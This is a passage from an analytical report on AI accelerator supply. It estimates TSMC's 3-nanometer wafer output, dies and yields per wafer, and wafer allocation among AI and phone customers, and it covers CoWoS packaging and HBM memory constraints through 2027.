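The gap widens if the suppliers were counting wafer starts, as TrendForce's wording suggests. Fabrication takes 14 to 20 weeks, so the wafers TSMC shipped between July and September entered the fab between mid-February and late June. Suppliers put wafer starts in that period at 150,000 to 175,000 a month. To earn $13.1 billion from those wafers, TSMC would have had to charge $25,000 to $29,000 for each, well above Epoch's range even after a 15% increase on $20,000. More likely, the suppliers were reporting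 capacity, or their figures are too low.

For the 2-nanometer process, the suppliers' figures seem too high rather than too low. TrendForce's report gives 50,000–60,000 wafer starts per month in the first half of 2026. Most of those wafers should have shipped by the end of the third quarter, when 2-nanometer revenue was about $3.2 billion. Dividing that revenue by three months of starts gives $17,600 to $21,200 per wafer, about the same as for N3, although the newer process costs substantially more to run. TSMC was therefore probably shipping fewer 2-nanometer wafers than the suppliers' figures suggest. This is a reason not to raise all such figures just because the N3 ones look low.

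The most plausible estimate of N3 output in the third quarter is 190,000–200,000 wafers per month, assuming that the average price had risen to $22,000–23,000 per wafer and that the fabs were running somewhat above their nameplate capacity.

### How many dies come from a wafer

A round wafer holds fewer rectangular dies than its area suggests, because the dies at the edge are incomplete. A common approximation is:

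dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4A − πd / √(2A)

Here d is the wafer's diameter and A is the area of a die. The first term divides the area of the wafer by the area of a die, and the second subtracts the partial dies along the edge. For a 300-millimeter wafer and a die of 800 square millimeters, the terms are 88 and 24, so about 64 whole dies fit. The share lost at the edge grows with die size, from less than a tenth for a phone processor of 100 square millimeters to more than a quarter for the 800-square-millimeter die.

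Epoch AI also assumes that the outermost 3 millimeters of the wafer are unusable. That reduces the usable diameter to 294 millimeters and the count to about 61.

Not all of these dies work. The simple yield model from the first section, e^(−A×D), gave a yield of 20% for a die of this size at 0.2 defects per square centimeter. This estimate is too pessimistic for accelerators, for two reasons.

Defects tend to cluster, so they damage fewer dies than the same number of randomly scattered defects would. Engineers often use the formula (1 + A×D/α)^(−α) instead, where a smaller α means more clustering. With α = 2, the estimated yield at 0.2 defects per square centimeter rises from 20% to 31%.

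Switching off faulty parts makes a much bigger difference. Most of an accelerator die consists of many copies of the same computing unit, and the manufacturer can sell the die with some of them disabled. Suppose these units cover 70% of the die and the design can tolerate a few bad ones. Only the other 30% has to be flawless, so the simple model gives a yield of about e^(−0.3×A×D), which is 62% at 0.2 defects per square centimeter and 79% at 0.1, ignoring the rare dies with too many bad units. The 70% is illustrative, but both results fall within the 50–85% range that Epoch AI considers typical for dies on advanced processes.

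The number of accelerators is then:

accelerators = wafers × dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield / dies per package

Packaging yield is the share of packages that survive assembly. Epoch estimates it at 95–99% for the more mature form of CoWoS and somewhat lower for the newer form that Nvidia adopted with Blackwell.

Nvidia's Rubin package has two large compute dies, each close to the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, about 860 square millimeters. If a wafer holds 61 dies of 800 square millimeters each, die yield is 50–85%, and packaging yield is 95%, one N3 wafer should be enough for 14 to 25 Rubin GPUs.

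### Why is SemiAnalysis's figure for Rubin so low?

Chiam and colleagues published a much lower estimate in March 2026. They expected smartphones to use 437,000 N3 wafers that year. If weak phone sales freed a quarter of those wafers, about 109,000, that would be enough for an additional 0.7 million Rubin GPUs or 1.5 million of Google's TPU v7. That is about 6.4 Rubin GPUs or 14 TPUs per wafer.

Rounding cannot explain the difference. A figure given as "0.7 million" could be anywhere from 0.65 to 0.75 million, which works out to 5.9 to 6.9 GPUs per wafer. The milder scenario, in which 5% of the wafers make 0.1 million Rubin GPUs, fits the same ratio after allowing for its heavier rounding.

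Nvidia has at times counted each compute die as a GPU, so that one package holds two. Under that definition, a wafer should yield 29 to 49 GPUs, which would make the estimate of 6.4 even harder to explain.

Low yield alone could account for the difference only if it were extremely low. At 6.4 packages per wafer and a packaging yield of 95%, 13 or 14 of the 61 dies would be usable, or 22%. The simple model without disabled units gives that yield at about 0.19 defects per square centimeter. But Nvidia can disable faulty units, and it uses N3P, a mature version of the process. Nvidia may also reject working dies that are too slow or use too much power, especially early in the ramp. That could put the yield below Epoch's range, though 22% would still be surprising.

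Rubin GPUs also need other N3 chips. Chiam and colleagues note that Nvidia's Vera processor, which runs alongside the GPUs, is made entirely on N3P, and that the rack's network switches and some of its optical components also use 3-nanometer chips. If their estimate includes wafers for all of these, each GPU accounts for more wafer area than its own two dies. A standard Rubin rack has one Vera processor for every two GPUs. As a rough guess, the processor and networking chips might add the equivalent of one more large die per GPU.

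| Assumptions | Rubin GPUs per wafer |
|---|---|
| Two dies per GPU, all working | 30 |
| Two dies per GPU, die yield of 50–85% | 14–25 |
| Three dies' worth of N3 per GPU, die yield of 50–85% | 10–16 |
| Three dies' worth of N3 per GPU, die yield of 33% | 6 |
| Chiam and colleagues | 6.4 |

All rows except the first and last include a packaging yield of 95%. The other chips are not enough to explain the gap at normal yields. Each GPU would have to use 4.5 large dies' worth of N3, including its own two, with a die yield of 50%, and almost eight with a yield of 85%. The other chips and a die yield of about a third would together produce the published figure, but the article confirms neither assumption.

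Timing is another possible explanation. An N3 wafer takes 24 to 30 weeks to become a sold accelerator, so only wafers started by early June to mid-July can be sold as accelerators that year. If Chiam and colleagues spread the freed wafers evenly over 2026 but counted only the GPUs finished that year, about half of the wafers would add no GPUs to the count. The actual ratio would then be about 13 Rubin GPUs per wafer, just below the range from the simple arithmetic.

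The same correction would also double the TPU figure, to about 29 TPUs per wafer. The TPU v7 also has two compute dies, so each wafer would need about 60 working dies. If each die measured 800 square millimeters, nearly every one would have to work. If each measured 500 square millimeters, about 106 would fit on a wafer, and a yield of 57% would be enough. The timing explanation is therefore plausible only if the TPU's dies are much smaller than Rubin's.

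Chiam and colleagues assume that a Rubin GPU needs 2.1 times as much N3 capacity as a TPU v7. Larger dies, lower yields and more supporting chips could each contribute to the difference. Chiam and colleagues do not give the die areas, yields or list of chips behind their conversion, so the low Rubin figure remains unexplained. The simple arithmetic is probably the better guide to how many GPUs can be made from a wafer once production is mature. The figure of 6.4 may be closer to what Nvidia could get early in the ramp if it also has to supply the rest of the rack.

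### Counting accelerators from sales

For past quarters, Epoch AI estimates the number of accelerators made without needing to know how many come from a wafer. It converts the sellers' revenue into units sold and adds chips they had made but not yet sold. It then uses dies per wafer and yield to calculate how many wafers those chips used.

Epoch's estimate for Google depends on several assumptions. Google does not report TPU sales, but Broadcom, which supplies the chips, forecast $10.7 billion in AI chip revenue for its fiscal second quarter of 2026. Epoch subtracts 40% for networking chips, which leaves $6.4 billion for custom accelerators, and assumes that Google accounts for 85% of the remainder, or about $5.5 billion. After adjusting for Broadcom's fiscal calendar and dividing by estimated prices, Epoch arrives at 441,000 TPUs for the first calendar quarter of 2026. About 310,000 of them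 are TPU v7s, with a 90% range of 232,000 to 399,000. Those v7s would have used about 23,000 N3 wafers at 14 per wafer, or about 11,000 at 29 per wafer.

Nvidia's unsold chips provide a check on part of the method. Accounting rules require Nvidia to value its inventory at no more than its production cost, so Epoch divides the inventory's value by an estimated production cost per chip. In April 2025, US export restrictions left Nvidia with H20 accelerators it could not sell, and it wrote off $1.9 billion of them. Dividing that by Epoch's cost estimate gives 600,000–700,000 chips, the same range as independent reports. This is good evidence for Epoch's estimate of the H20's cost but little evidence about Rubin yields, since the H20 does not use N3.

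Forecasts of how many accelerators TSMC's future wafers will yield have to rely on the number per wafer, because there are no sales to count yet. According to 정's figures, N3 output should grow by 30,000 wafers per month between the end of 2026 and mid-2027. If all of those wafers went to Rubin GPUs, and there was enough memory and packaging, they would be enough for about 190,000 GPUs per month at SemiAnalysis's ratio, or 540,000 at 18 per wafer, which corresponds to a die yield of 62%. The uncertainty in N3 output is much smaller, at perhaps 10–20%.

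## Who gets the 3-nanometer wafers

TSMC will make about 2 million N3 wafers in 2026 if its fabs keep up their third-quarter pace until December, and its customers want far more. On TSMC's July earnings call, a Deutsche Bank analyst said he and others assumed demand for 3-nanometer and newer processes was 30–50% above supply, and asked whether the real figure was much larger. Wei gave no number but called the gap "very big". If the gap were 30–50%, customers would on average receive 67–77% of the wafers they want.

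### Why demand arrived at once

In 2025, most AI accelerators still used the N5 family. Epoch AI lists Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell, Google's TPU v6 and Amazon's Trainium2 among them. Their successors all moved to N3 within about a year of each other.

| Accelerator | Process | Production |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia Rubin | N3P | Ramping in 2026 |
| Google TPU v7 | N3E | Since 2025, with much higher volume in 2026 |
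| Google TPU v8 | N3 family | Transition from v7 begins in 2026 |
| Amazon Trainium3 | N3P | First wafers in early 2026, large output in the second half |
| AMD MI350 | N3 family | Before 2026 |
| AMD MI400 | N2 for the compute dies, N3 for supporting dies | Follows MI350 |
| Meta MTIA | N3 family | Much lower volume than the others |

The table follows Chiam and colleagues. Epoch AI also puts the MI350 and TPU v7 on 3-nanometer processes, and TrendForce does the same for Rubin. The other rows have no second source.

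Phone makers were still using N3 when AI accelerators moved to it. Apple used it for three generations of iPhone processors, the A17 to the A19, and for its M3 to M5 Mac chips. Qualcomm, MediaTek and Intel were also large customers. Most of the phone companies did not begin moving their best chips to N2 until 2026, so phone and accelerator makers wanted the same wafers for much of that year.

Accelerators are also deployed with other N3 chips, including the Vera processors and optical components in Rubin racks. Chiam and colleagues name three network switches that use N3: NVLink 6, which connects the GPUs within a rack, and Tomahawk 6 and Spectrum 6, which connect racks to each other. In July, Wei added that AI agents were increasing demand for ordinary processors in data centers, and that nearly all the companies designing those processors were TSMC customers.

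The switch to N3 is also incomplete. Chiam and colleagues expected Nvidia to ship more Blackwells than Rubins in 2026, so a large part of Nvidia's demand for N3 is still to come.

### How much of N3 goes to AI?

The two main estimates look as if they contradict each other, but they measure different things.

| | Epoch AI | Chiam and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chips counted | Accelerators from Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon | All accelerators, plus host processors and network chips |
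| Wafers counted | All 3- to 5-nanometer wafers worldwide | TSMC's N3 wafers |
| AI's share | About 11% in 2024 and 2025 | Just under 60% in 2026, 86% in 2027 (forecast) |

Epoch AI separately estimates that the four designers used about 12% of wafers in 2025 alone, or roughly 400,000 of 3.2–3.5 million. Because chips take months to finish, Epoch matches 2025 chip production with wafers from September 2024 to August 2025, when few accelerators used N3. Epoch probably undercounts Google's and Amazon's wafers slightly because it leaves out chips they had in production or in storage.

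We can roughly compare the two estimates by converting AI's share of N3 wafers into a share of N3 and N5 wafers combined. TSMC earned about $11 billion per quarter from N5 wafers in the first three quarters of 2026. If an N5 wafer costs about $15,000, which fits Patel and Ahmad's estimate that N3E cost 35% more, TSMC makes about 3 million of them a year. Adding 2 million N3 wafers gives 5 million. AI's 60% of N3 is 1.2 million wafers, or 24% of that total.

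The change from 12% to 60% has two parts. AI's share of the combined total doubled from 12% to 24%, both because of growth and because Chiam and colleagues count more kinds of chips. Measuring the same wafers against N3 alone then raises the share to 60%. The true increase in AI's share of the combined total is somewhat larger, because the 24% leaves out Blackwell and other accelerators still on N5.

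The forecast of 86% for 2027 implies a severe shortage of wafers for everyone else. Based on the suppliers' figures in the previous section, fabs could make about 2.4 million N3 wafers that year.

| N3 wafers | 2026 | 2027, if the forecast is right |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 1.2 million | 2.1 million |
| All other uses | 0.8 million | 0.3 million |
| Total | 2.0 million | 2.4 million |

More than half of the additional AI wafers would come from other customers, and the rest from new capacity. Chiam and colleagues made the forecast in March 2026, a month before TSMC announced its plan for three new N3 fabs. Only the Tainan fab can add much capacity in 2027, so the plan probably does not change the forecast much.

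TSMC does not publish N3 revenue by market, so the forecast is hard to check directly. Its total revenue by market, from the three earnings calls of 2026, allows a partial check.

| 2026 | High-performance computing | Smartphones | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $21.9 billion | $9.3 billion | $35.9 billion |
| Second quarter | $26.5 billion | $8.8 billion | $40.2 billion |
| Third quarter | $31.8 billion | $9.8 billion | $46.7 billion |

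High-performance computing, which also includes PC processors, accounted for about nine tenths of the revenue growth, while phone revenue stayed roughly level. This is consistent with a rising AI share of N3 but is little help in predicting whether that share will reach 86%.

### How TSMC divides the wafers

A customer starts to establish its claim on N3 wafers years before they are made, by designing a chip for the process and forecasting its demand. A company that has already done both is in a much better position than one that first asks for wafers during the shortage.

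A shortage also gives customers a reason to order more wafers than they need. If a company needs 100 wafers and expects to receive 75% of what it orders, it can order 133. TSMC inspects data centers, which helps it detect inflated orders. The inspections probably also affect allocation, because a customer's forecast is more believable when the data centers for its chips are already being built.

TSMC also has to keep different kinds of chips in proportion. In July, Wei said the company was working with customers to balance wafer allocation across CPUs, GPUs and other accelerators. Nvidia's Rubin racks need Vera CPUs as well as GPUs, so extra wafers for GPUs alone would leave Nvidia with GPUs it could not install.

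It is less clear how much prepayments matter. A customer that prepays gives the manufacturer cash before delivery, usually in return for reserved capacity, while a purchase commitment is only a promise to buy. Epoch AI assumes that Nvidia and AMD have advance purchase commitments with TSMC, but neither TSMC nor the analysts mentioned prepayments on the July call. Epoch AI also cites reports that some memory customers offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix. TSMC needs such money less because it has plenty of cash but too little cleanroom space. A prepayment could therefore move a customer up the queue, but it would not soon increase TSMC's wafer output.

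Wei also said that TSMC does not invest in its customers or finance them.

### Did TSMC raise its prices?

Analysts cited by TrendForce already expected prices for advanced processes to rise by 3–10% in 2026. In May, TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Eyes Up to 15% 3nm Price Hike in 2H26* (2026) relayed a report from Taiwan's *Commercial Times* of a further N3 price increase of up to 15% in the second half of the year, possibly followed by another 5–10% in 2027.

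Later reports disagree about whether the first of these increases happened. Culpium's *TSMC Clients Handed Price Hikes Across All Advanced Nodes* also dated the increases to the second half of 2026, but put them at about 5–10%. It described conflicting figures and suggested that they varied by client and product. In July, however, Financial News (2026) reported that TSMC had finished negotiations that month and would apply the increases from early 2027, to give customers time to respond.

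These reports may describe two separate rounds of increases. But Financial News reports that TSMC chose to delay raising prices, so a full 15% increase in 2026 is unlikely. A smaller increase for some customers is still possible.

TSMC's results do not show whether it raised N3 wafer prices. A 15% price increase on all N3 wafers from the start of the third quarter would have raised its gross margin by about 1.3 percentage points. TSMC had expected the 2-nanometer ramp to lower the margin by 3–4 points, but the margin fell by only 1.3 points, so something else raised it by roughly 2 points. Higher prices could explain part of this, as could the productivity gains that TSMC mentioned.

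The answer also matters for the previous section's estimate of N3 output, which is too low if prices rose by less than 10%.

Even the full 15% increase would be small for an accelerator company. It would add $3,000 to the price of a $20,000 wafer, or $120 to $215 per Rubin GPU if each wafer yields 14 to 25 GPUs. According to Epoch AI, memory made up about two thirds of the cost of accelerator components by the end of 2025, so a 15% increase in the cost of logic would raise the total component cost by at most 5%.

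Phone makers are less able to afford higher chip prices. TrendForce cites an estimate from the Chinese site MyDrivers that the move to 2 nanometers and TSMC's price increases could together add $10–20 to the cost of each Apple A20 Pro processor. Apple can probably absorb that, but makers of cheaper phones are already paying much more for memory.

TSMC could charge far more than it does. Wei joked in July that he envied a memory company's 86% gross margin, compared with TSMC's 68%. At its current costs, TSMC could match that margin by charging about 2.3 times as much. Wei said that customers could not survive a sudden four- or fivefold price increase and that TSMC did not want to force them out of the market. Because TSMC keeps its prices below what AI companies would pay, it has to ration the wafers.

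### Is TSMC a kingmaker?

Chiam and colleagues call TSMC a "kingmaker" among the customers competing for N3, and write that it is giving AI companies clear priority over consumer electronics in 2026. One reason they give is that accelerators have large dies and complex packaging, so TSMC earns more from each one. The others are that AI has brought most of TSMC's recent growth, and that the large AI developers have made commitments that let TSMC see demand years ahead.

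In April, Wei told investors that "we do not pick-and-choose or play favorites among our customers", according to TSMC's transcript. He has an obvious reason to say so, since every customer that gets too few wafers will wonder who got them instead.

The two accounts are compatible if TSMC applies the same rules to everyone and those rules favor AI. If TSMC allocates wafers according to believable long-term forecasts, it will give more of them to fast-growing customers, even if it has no preference between Nvidia and Qualcomm. But TSMC has to judge which forecasts to believe, and Wei admitted in July that its judgment might be wrong. When demand is this far above supply, those judgments help determine how many accelerators each company can sell. "Kingmaker" therefore seems a fair description of TSMC's power, though no public evidence shows that it uses this power to favor particular companies.

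An analyst from Arete Research said in July that TSMC's top five customers appeared to account for a larger share of its business than ever before. Wei replied that he was not concerned, because many new companies were entering the AI industry.

TrendForce reports that analysts cited by CNBC expected Nvidia to overtake Apple as TSMC's largest customer in 2026, accounting for about $33 billion, or 22%, of TSMC's revenue. Those figures imply total revenue of $150 billion, which is now too low. If revenue reaches about $176 billion, $33 billion would be 19% of it, and a 22% share would be $39 billion.

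### Phone makers move to 2 nanometers

A phone company that cannot get enough N3 wafers can keep selling an older chip for longer or move to N2 early. Liu (2026) reports in *Cloud AI squeezes 2nm capacity, pressuring mobile SoCs* that phone-chip companies are upgrading their flagship products to 2 nanometers together in 2026, mainly to avoid the heavily booked N3 process and secure more supply.

The shift probably has more than one cause. Chiam and colleagues attribute part of it to existing plans and say the N3 shortage sped it up.

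TSMC's revenue suggests that the move is well under way. Between the second and third quarters, N2 revenue rose by about $2.1 billion, while phone revenue across all processes rose by about $0.9 billion. If phone chips contributed more than $0.9 billion of the N2 increase, phone revenue from older processes fell. Phone chips probably did contribute that much, since the new flagship phone chips use N2, but TSMC also sells N2 wafers for AI and does not publish the split.

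Weak phone sales are freeing some N3 wafers too. In March, Chiam and colleagues wrote that phone-chip companies had placed orders for low single-digit growth in 2026, but that a decline of more than 10% looked likely. Expensive memory was pushing up phone prices. In April, Wei also described a slightly softer market for phones and PCs, but said high-end phones continued to do better. Companies that sell cheaper phones are therefore the most likely to give up N3 wafers voluntarily.

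A phone maker that keeps using an older N3 design avoids the cost of a new design but still needs N3 wafers. To escape the shortage, it would have to use N5 or an older process, and its new phones would be slower or use more power than competitors' phones.

N2 may not offer much relief for long. Liu reports that cloud AI is already tightening N2 capacity, and AMD plans to use the process for the MI400's compute dies. TechNode's *TSMC's 2nm monthly capacity to reach 100,000 wafers* (2026) also describes AI customers moving to both processes. But TSMC is adding N2 capacity quickly. A Goldman Sachs analyst cited a TSMC chart showing growth of about 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, and Wei said in July that the company had since expanded its plans.

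### Changes in late 2026

Supply chain sources quoted in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) said Nvidia and Apple still dominated TSMC's advanced processes and packaging in September. Apple's position on N3 should weaken as its phone chips move to N2, although its Mac chips up to the M5 use N3.

Chen reports that Amazon's chip subsidiary, Annapurna Labs, had received more N3 capacity because Amazon had sent more AI chip designs to TSMC for manufacturing. This fits the view that TSMC allocates capacity based on finished designs as well as forecasts. Production takes so long that wafers that entered the fab in mid-September would not add to Amazon's supply until March or April 2027. New designs would take longer, because Amazon has to test the first chips before ordering large volumes.

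Google's allocation is harder to follow. Chen's headline gives the TPU as one reason for changes in TSMC's capacity. Chiam and colleagues expected TPU volume to rise sharply in 2026, partly to supply outside customers such as the AI developer Anthropic. Google therefore needs N3 wafers for its own services and for companies that compete with those services.

### What a small buyer can get

Small AI developers rarely deal with TSMC. They rent accelerators from cloud providers or, less often, buy them from companies such as Nvidia, but larger customers have usually reserved them first.

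A developer that wants 1,000 Rubin GPUs needs 40 to 70 N3 wafers at 14 to 25 GPUs per wafer, or about 160 at the much lower ratio from Chiam and colleagues. Even 160 wafers is less than 0.1% of a month's N3 production. But TSMC allocates those wafers to Nvidia, and Nvidia and the cloud companies decide who gets the finished GPUs.

By March 2026, Chiam and colleagues had asked every specialized GPU cloud company they knew for small clusters to rent, and all the available ones were already under contract. Short-term rental prices were still rising, even for Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, which were almost two generations old. This is one firm's experience from nine months ago, but N3 supply has remained tight since. Larger developers were short too. Chiam and colleagues thought Anthropic, which had added $6 billion in annualized revenue in February alone, would have added more with more computing power.

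A developer without a long-term contract can either rent older GPUs at a high price, if it can find any, or commit to newer ones well in advance. A long contract is riskier for a young company, which may not know how much computing power it will need or whether it will be able to pay for it.

A new company that started designing its own accelerator in December 2026 would have its first chips in mid-2028 at the earliest, assuming a year for design and half a year for manufacturing. Both new Tainan fabs should be in production by then, but TSMC is already planning their output around forecasts from existing customers.

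## Packaging and memory as limits on accelerator output

An N3 wafer adds to the supply of accelerators only if there is memory to place next to its dies and a packaging line to join them. Output therefore depends on the smallest of three supplies:

accelerators = packaging yield × min(good logic dies / dies per package, packaging slots, memory stacks / stacks per package)

A packaging slot is room on the line for one package. The table uses invented round numbers for one month. It assumes that each accelerator needs two logic dies and eight memory stacks, and that every package works.

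| | Logic dies, enough for | Packaging slots | Memory, enough for | Accelerators made |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100,000 | 80,000 | 90,000 | 80,000 |
| 25% more wafers | 125,000 | 80,000 | 90,000 | 80,000 |
| 25% more packaging as well | 125,000 | 100,000 | 90,000 | 90,000 |

The extra wafers produce 50,000 more good dies but do not increase accelerator output. The extra packaging raises output by only 12.5% before memory runs out.

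### What CoWoS does and how it fails

TSMC attaches tested logic dies and HBM stacks to the interposer with tiny solder bumps, then mounts the interposer on a substrate, which connects the package to the circuit board. Many interposers are made on one 300-millimeter wafer, and the industry measures CoWoS capacity in these wafers. They are separate from the N3 wafers that supply the logic dies.

In the older version, CoWoS-S, the interposer is a single piece of silicon. CoWoS-L, which Nvidia adopted with Blackwell, places small silicon bridges inside a layer of cheaper material, so that only the areas between neighboring dies need the densest wiring. The materials expand by different amounts when heated, which can bend the package and break connections. CoWoS-L yields were low at first, and Epoch AI credits a mask change with solving the problem by late 2024.

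One bad connection can ruin the whole package. In a package with two logic dies and eight memory stacks, each of the ten attachments has to succeed 99.8% of the time for 98% of packages to work (0.998^10 = 0.98). Epoch AI estimates that the four largest designers spent $38.5 billion on logic and memory in 2025, so each percentage point of packaging failures would have destroyed almost $400 million worth of those parts.

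TSMC has little left to gain from better CoWoS packaging yields. They had passed 98% by May 2026, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026), so eliminating every remaining failure would increase output by only about 2%.

Package size matters more. TSMC now mass-produces packages five times as large as the largest area a lithography machine can print at once, and is developing versions nine and fourteen times as large, according to 张. The printable area is 860 square millimeters, so a package five times as large covers 4,300 square millimeters, equal to a square with sides of about 66 millimeters. Twelve such squares fit on a 300-millimeter wafer. At nine times the printable area, only five fit, so a package 1.8 times as large uses 2.4 times as much of the wafer. Large squares waste a lot of space on a round wafer, which is one reason TSMC is developing CoPoS,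 a method that uses rectangular panels.

### How fast is CoWoS capacity growing?

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity. The figures below up to 2025 are estimates that Epoch AI collected from industry reports, and the later ones are forecasts.

| End of year | CoWoS wafers per month | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
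| 2026 | 90,000–110,000 | Epoch AI |
| 2026 | 130,000 | Taiwanese press, September 2026 |
| 2028 | 260,000 | Taiwanese press, September 2026 |

Forecasts for the end of 2026 have kept rising. In June 2025, the Taiwanese research firm DIGITIMES expected 88,000 wafers per month. AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), an AI-drafted summary of an article in Taiwan's *TechNews*, gives 130,000. The source is weak, but its figure is recent and fits the earlier upward revisions. A range of 110,000–130,000 seems more likely than Epoch AI's range.

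AsiaAI.FYI describes the 260,000 as TSMC's plan. 정, also drawing on Taiwanese press, writes only that an expansion to that level is under discussion, so the number should not count as an official target. In July, *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) attributed the figure for 2027 to market chatter.

These numbers are roughly consistent with a separate forecast of accelerator shipments. DIGITIMES's *2027年高階運算晶片封裝由台積電主導 日月光、艾克爾產能將擴增* (2026) forecasts worldwide shipments of 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, with TSMC packaging 85.8% of them, or 22.3 million. If TSMC's capacity rises steadily from 130,000 to 200,000 wafers per month over the year, it can process about 2 million CoWoS wafers. That is about 11 accelerators per wafer, close to the 12 large packages calculated above. The comparison is inexact because some accelerators have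 smaller packages and some of the capacity goes to other chips.

Packaging capacity grew almost fivefold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025, far faster than TSMC could have added N3 fabs. Packaging tools are simpler, and Chen put their delivery times at seven to nine months or more. But in July, toolmakers were still waiting for TSMC to decide how to divide its orders. Tools ordered in August would arrive in March 2027 at the earliest and would then need installation and testing.

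TSMC may also raise the price of CoWoS packaging. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* relays an October report that TSMC has not confirmed. Epoch AI assumes that a CoWoS-L wafer costs $17,000, so at 12 packages per wafer, a 20% increase would add about $280 per package. That is unlikely to deter accelerator buyers.

### Other packagers and Intel's EMIB

TSMC can send some packaging work to contractors. ASE, its subsidiary SPIL, and Amkor offer processes similar to CoWoS. Chiam and colleagues report that Nvidia used Amkor to package H200 accelerators meant for China. AsiaAI.FYI reports that UMC, another Taiwanese foundry, also benefits from the overflow.

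By November 2026, TSMC was giving accelerators priority on its CoWoS lines, which were full, and orders for server CPUs were moving to outside packaging contractors, according to DIGITIMES's *伺服器CPU轉向類CoWoS 日月光與矽品產能2027首超Amkor* (2026). This shift helps accelerator makers by freeing capacity at TSMC. DIGITIMES also forecasts that companies other than TSMC will package about 3.7 million accelerators in 2027.

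Intel's alternative design, EMIB, embeds small silicon bridges directly in the substrate, under the edges of neighboring dies, so it doesn't need a large interposer. This makes very large packages easier to build. In *AI Boom Drives Demand for Ultra-Large Packaging* (2025), TrendForce expected cloud companies to move some of their own accelerators from CoWoS to EMIB for that reason. Chiam and colleagues write that EMIB is being adopted to different degrees for Trainium and the TPU. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges, and TrendForce's *advanced packaging market trends* describes reports of much better yields.

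Wei welcomed EMIB-T on TSMC's July call. He said TSMC's packaging was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" and that alternatives would help the company sell more wafers. An accelerator that Intel packages can still contain dies from TSMC, which earns far more from wafers than from packaging. TSMC still has a long-term interest in keeping the packaging business, and TrendForce reports that it is developing a method similar to EMIB.

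Designers have to choose the package well before production because it determines where the connections on the logic die go and how the substrate is wired. Switching to EMIB would not relieve a shortage of N3 wafers or HBM.

### Why HBM uses so much wafer capacity

HBM is a form of DRAM, the ordinary working memory in phones and computers, and is made in the same kind of fab. Chiam and colleagues estimate that a bit of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a bit of ordinary DRAM. For HBM4, the newest generation, the ratio is close to four.

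HBM dies need space for the vertical connections that run through the stack and for a much wider data interface, so fewer bits fit on each wafer than with ordinary DRAM. Stacking also lowers the yield. If each layer has a 99% chance of being good after stacking, 92% of eight-layer stacks work, but only 89% of twelve-layer ones. TPU v8 and Trainium3 are moving from eight layers to twelve. Nvidia wants each HBM4 data connection to run at about 11 gigabits per second, and memory makers have trouble producing enough stacks that reach that speed.

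Chiam and colleagues' figures imply that HBM accounts for about 9% of the DRAM bits customers want in 2026. If HBM needs three times as much wafer capacity per bit as ordinary DRAM, that demand would take up 22% of DRAM wafers. If it needs four times as much, the share would be 28%. Making more HBM therefore displaces a disproportionate amount of ordinary memory.

HBM takes up more wafer area per gigabyte than ordinary memory, so it becomes less attractive to produce when ordinary memory prices rise. Suppose, with invented prices, that a wafer can hold either 3,000 gigabytes of ordinary memory at $5 per gigabyte or 1,000 gigabytes of HBM. The maker needs at least $15 per gigabyte of HBM to earn the same $15,000. If ordinary memory rises to $10, HBM has to bring in $30, plus the extra cost of stacking. Contracts fix HBM prices in advance, so they cannot quickly follow a rise in ordinary memory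 prices.

In March 2026, Chiam and colleagues wrote that profit margins on ordinary memory had approached or passed those on contracted high-bandwidth memory (HBM). They expected that accelerator companies would have to offer higher prices to get more HBM, especially in negotiations for 2027.

Weak sales of phones and PCs free only a limited amount of capacity for HBM. Chiam and colleagues calculate that a 25% fall in consumer device shipments would free ordinary memory bits equal to nearly 80% of 2026 HBM demand. If the same wafers were used for HBM, they would meet only 20–27% of that demand, and the memory makers would also need more stacking equipment. Chiam and colleagues' main forecast was a fall of 10–15%, which they believed the memory companies had already planned for.

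AI servers also need more ordinary memory. Each Vera processor has 1,536 gigabytes, three times as much as its predecessor. There is one Vera for every two GPUs, which works out to 768 gigabytes per GPU. Making that much memory takes about two thirds as much wafer capacity as making the GPU's 288 gigabytes of HBM4. If memory makers moved too many wafers to HBM, Nvidia could have finished GPUs but too little ordinary memory for the Vera processors that run them.

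### Three suppliers

SK Hynix is the largest of the three HBM makers, ahead of Samsung and Micron. Micron earned nearly $2 billion from HBM in the quarter that ended in August 2025. By Epoch AI's estimates, that was a little over a fifth of the world market, up from roughly 15% half a year earlier. These estimates are rough because they rely partly on outside figures for market share.

Customers cannot freely switch suppliers, because they have to qualify each company's HBM stacks for each accelerator design. In March, Chiam and colleagues judged that SK Hynix and Samsung were closer than Micron to the speeds Nvidia wanted. A buyer that insists on the fastest HBM4 may therefore have only two suppliers.

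Long-term contracts leave less memory for later buyers. AsiaAI.FYI reported in a September headline that Samsung had committed 70% of its memory capacity until 2031 and that Nvidia still faced shortages.

### Memory became the largest cost

Epoch AI estimates what Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon spent on the components of their accelerators.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| HBM | $12.1 billion | $31.5 billion | 160% |
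| CoWoS | $4.0 billion | $8.3 billion | 108% |
| Logic | $3.1 billion | $7.0 billion | 126% |
| Other parts | $2.8 billion | $5.3 billion | 89% |
| Total | $22.0 billion | $52.1 billion | 137% |

HBM rose from 55% of the total in 2024 to 60% in 2025, and to nearly two thirds by the last quarter of 2025. Newer accelerators carry much more HBM. Nvidia's H200 has 141 gigabytes, and the later B300 has 288. Chiam and colleagues expect Rubin Ultra, the version after Rubin, to have about four times as much as Rubin.

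A component can limit output whatever its share of the cost. CoWoS made up only 16% of spending in 2025, but an accelerator cannot ship without it.

### How the bottleneck moved

The shares of world supply that the four designers used give a better idea of where the limit was.

| | CoWoS | HBM |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | 98% | 64% |
| First quarter of 2025 | 99% | 85% |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 84% | 97% |

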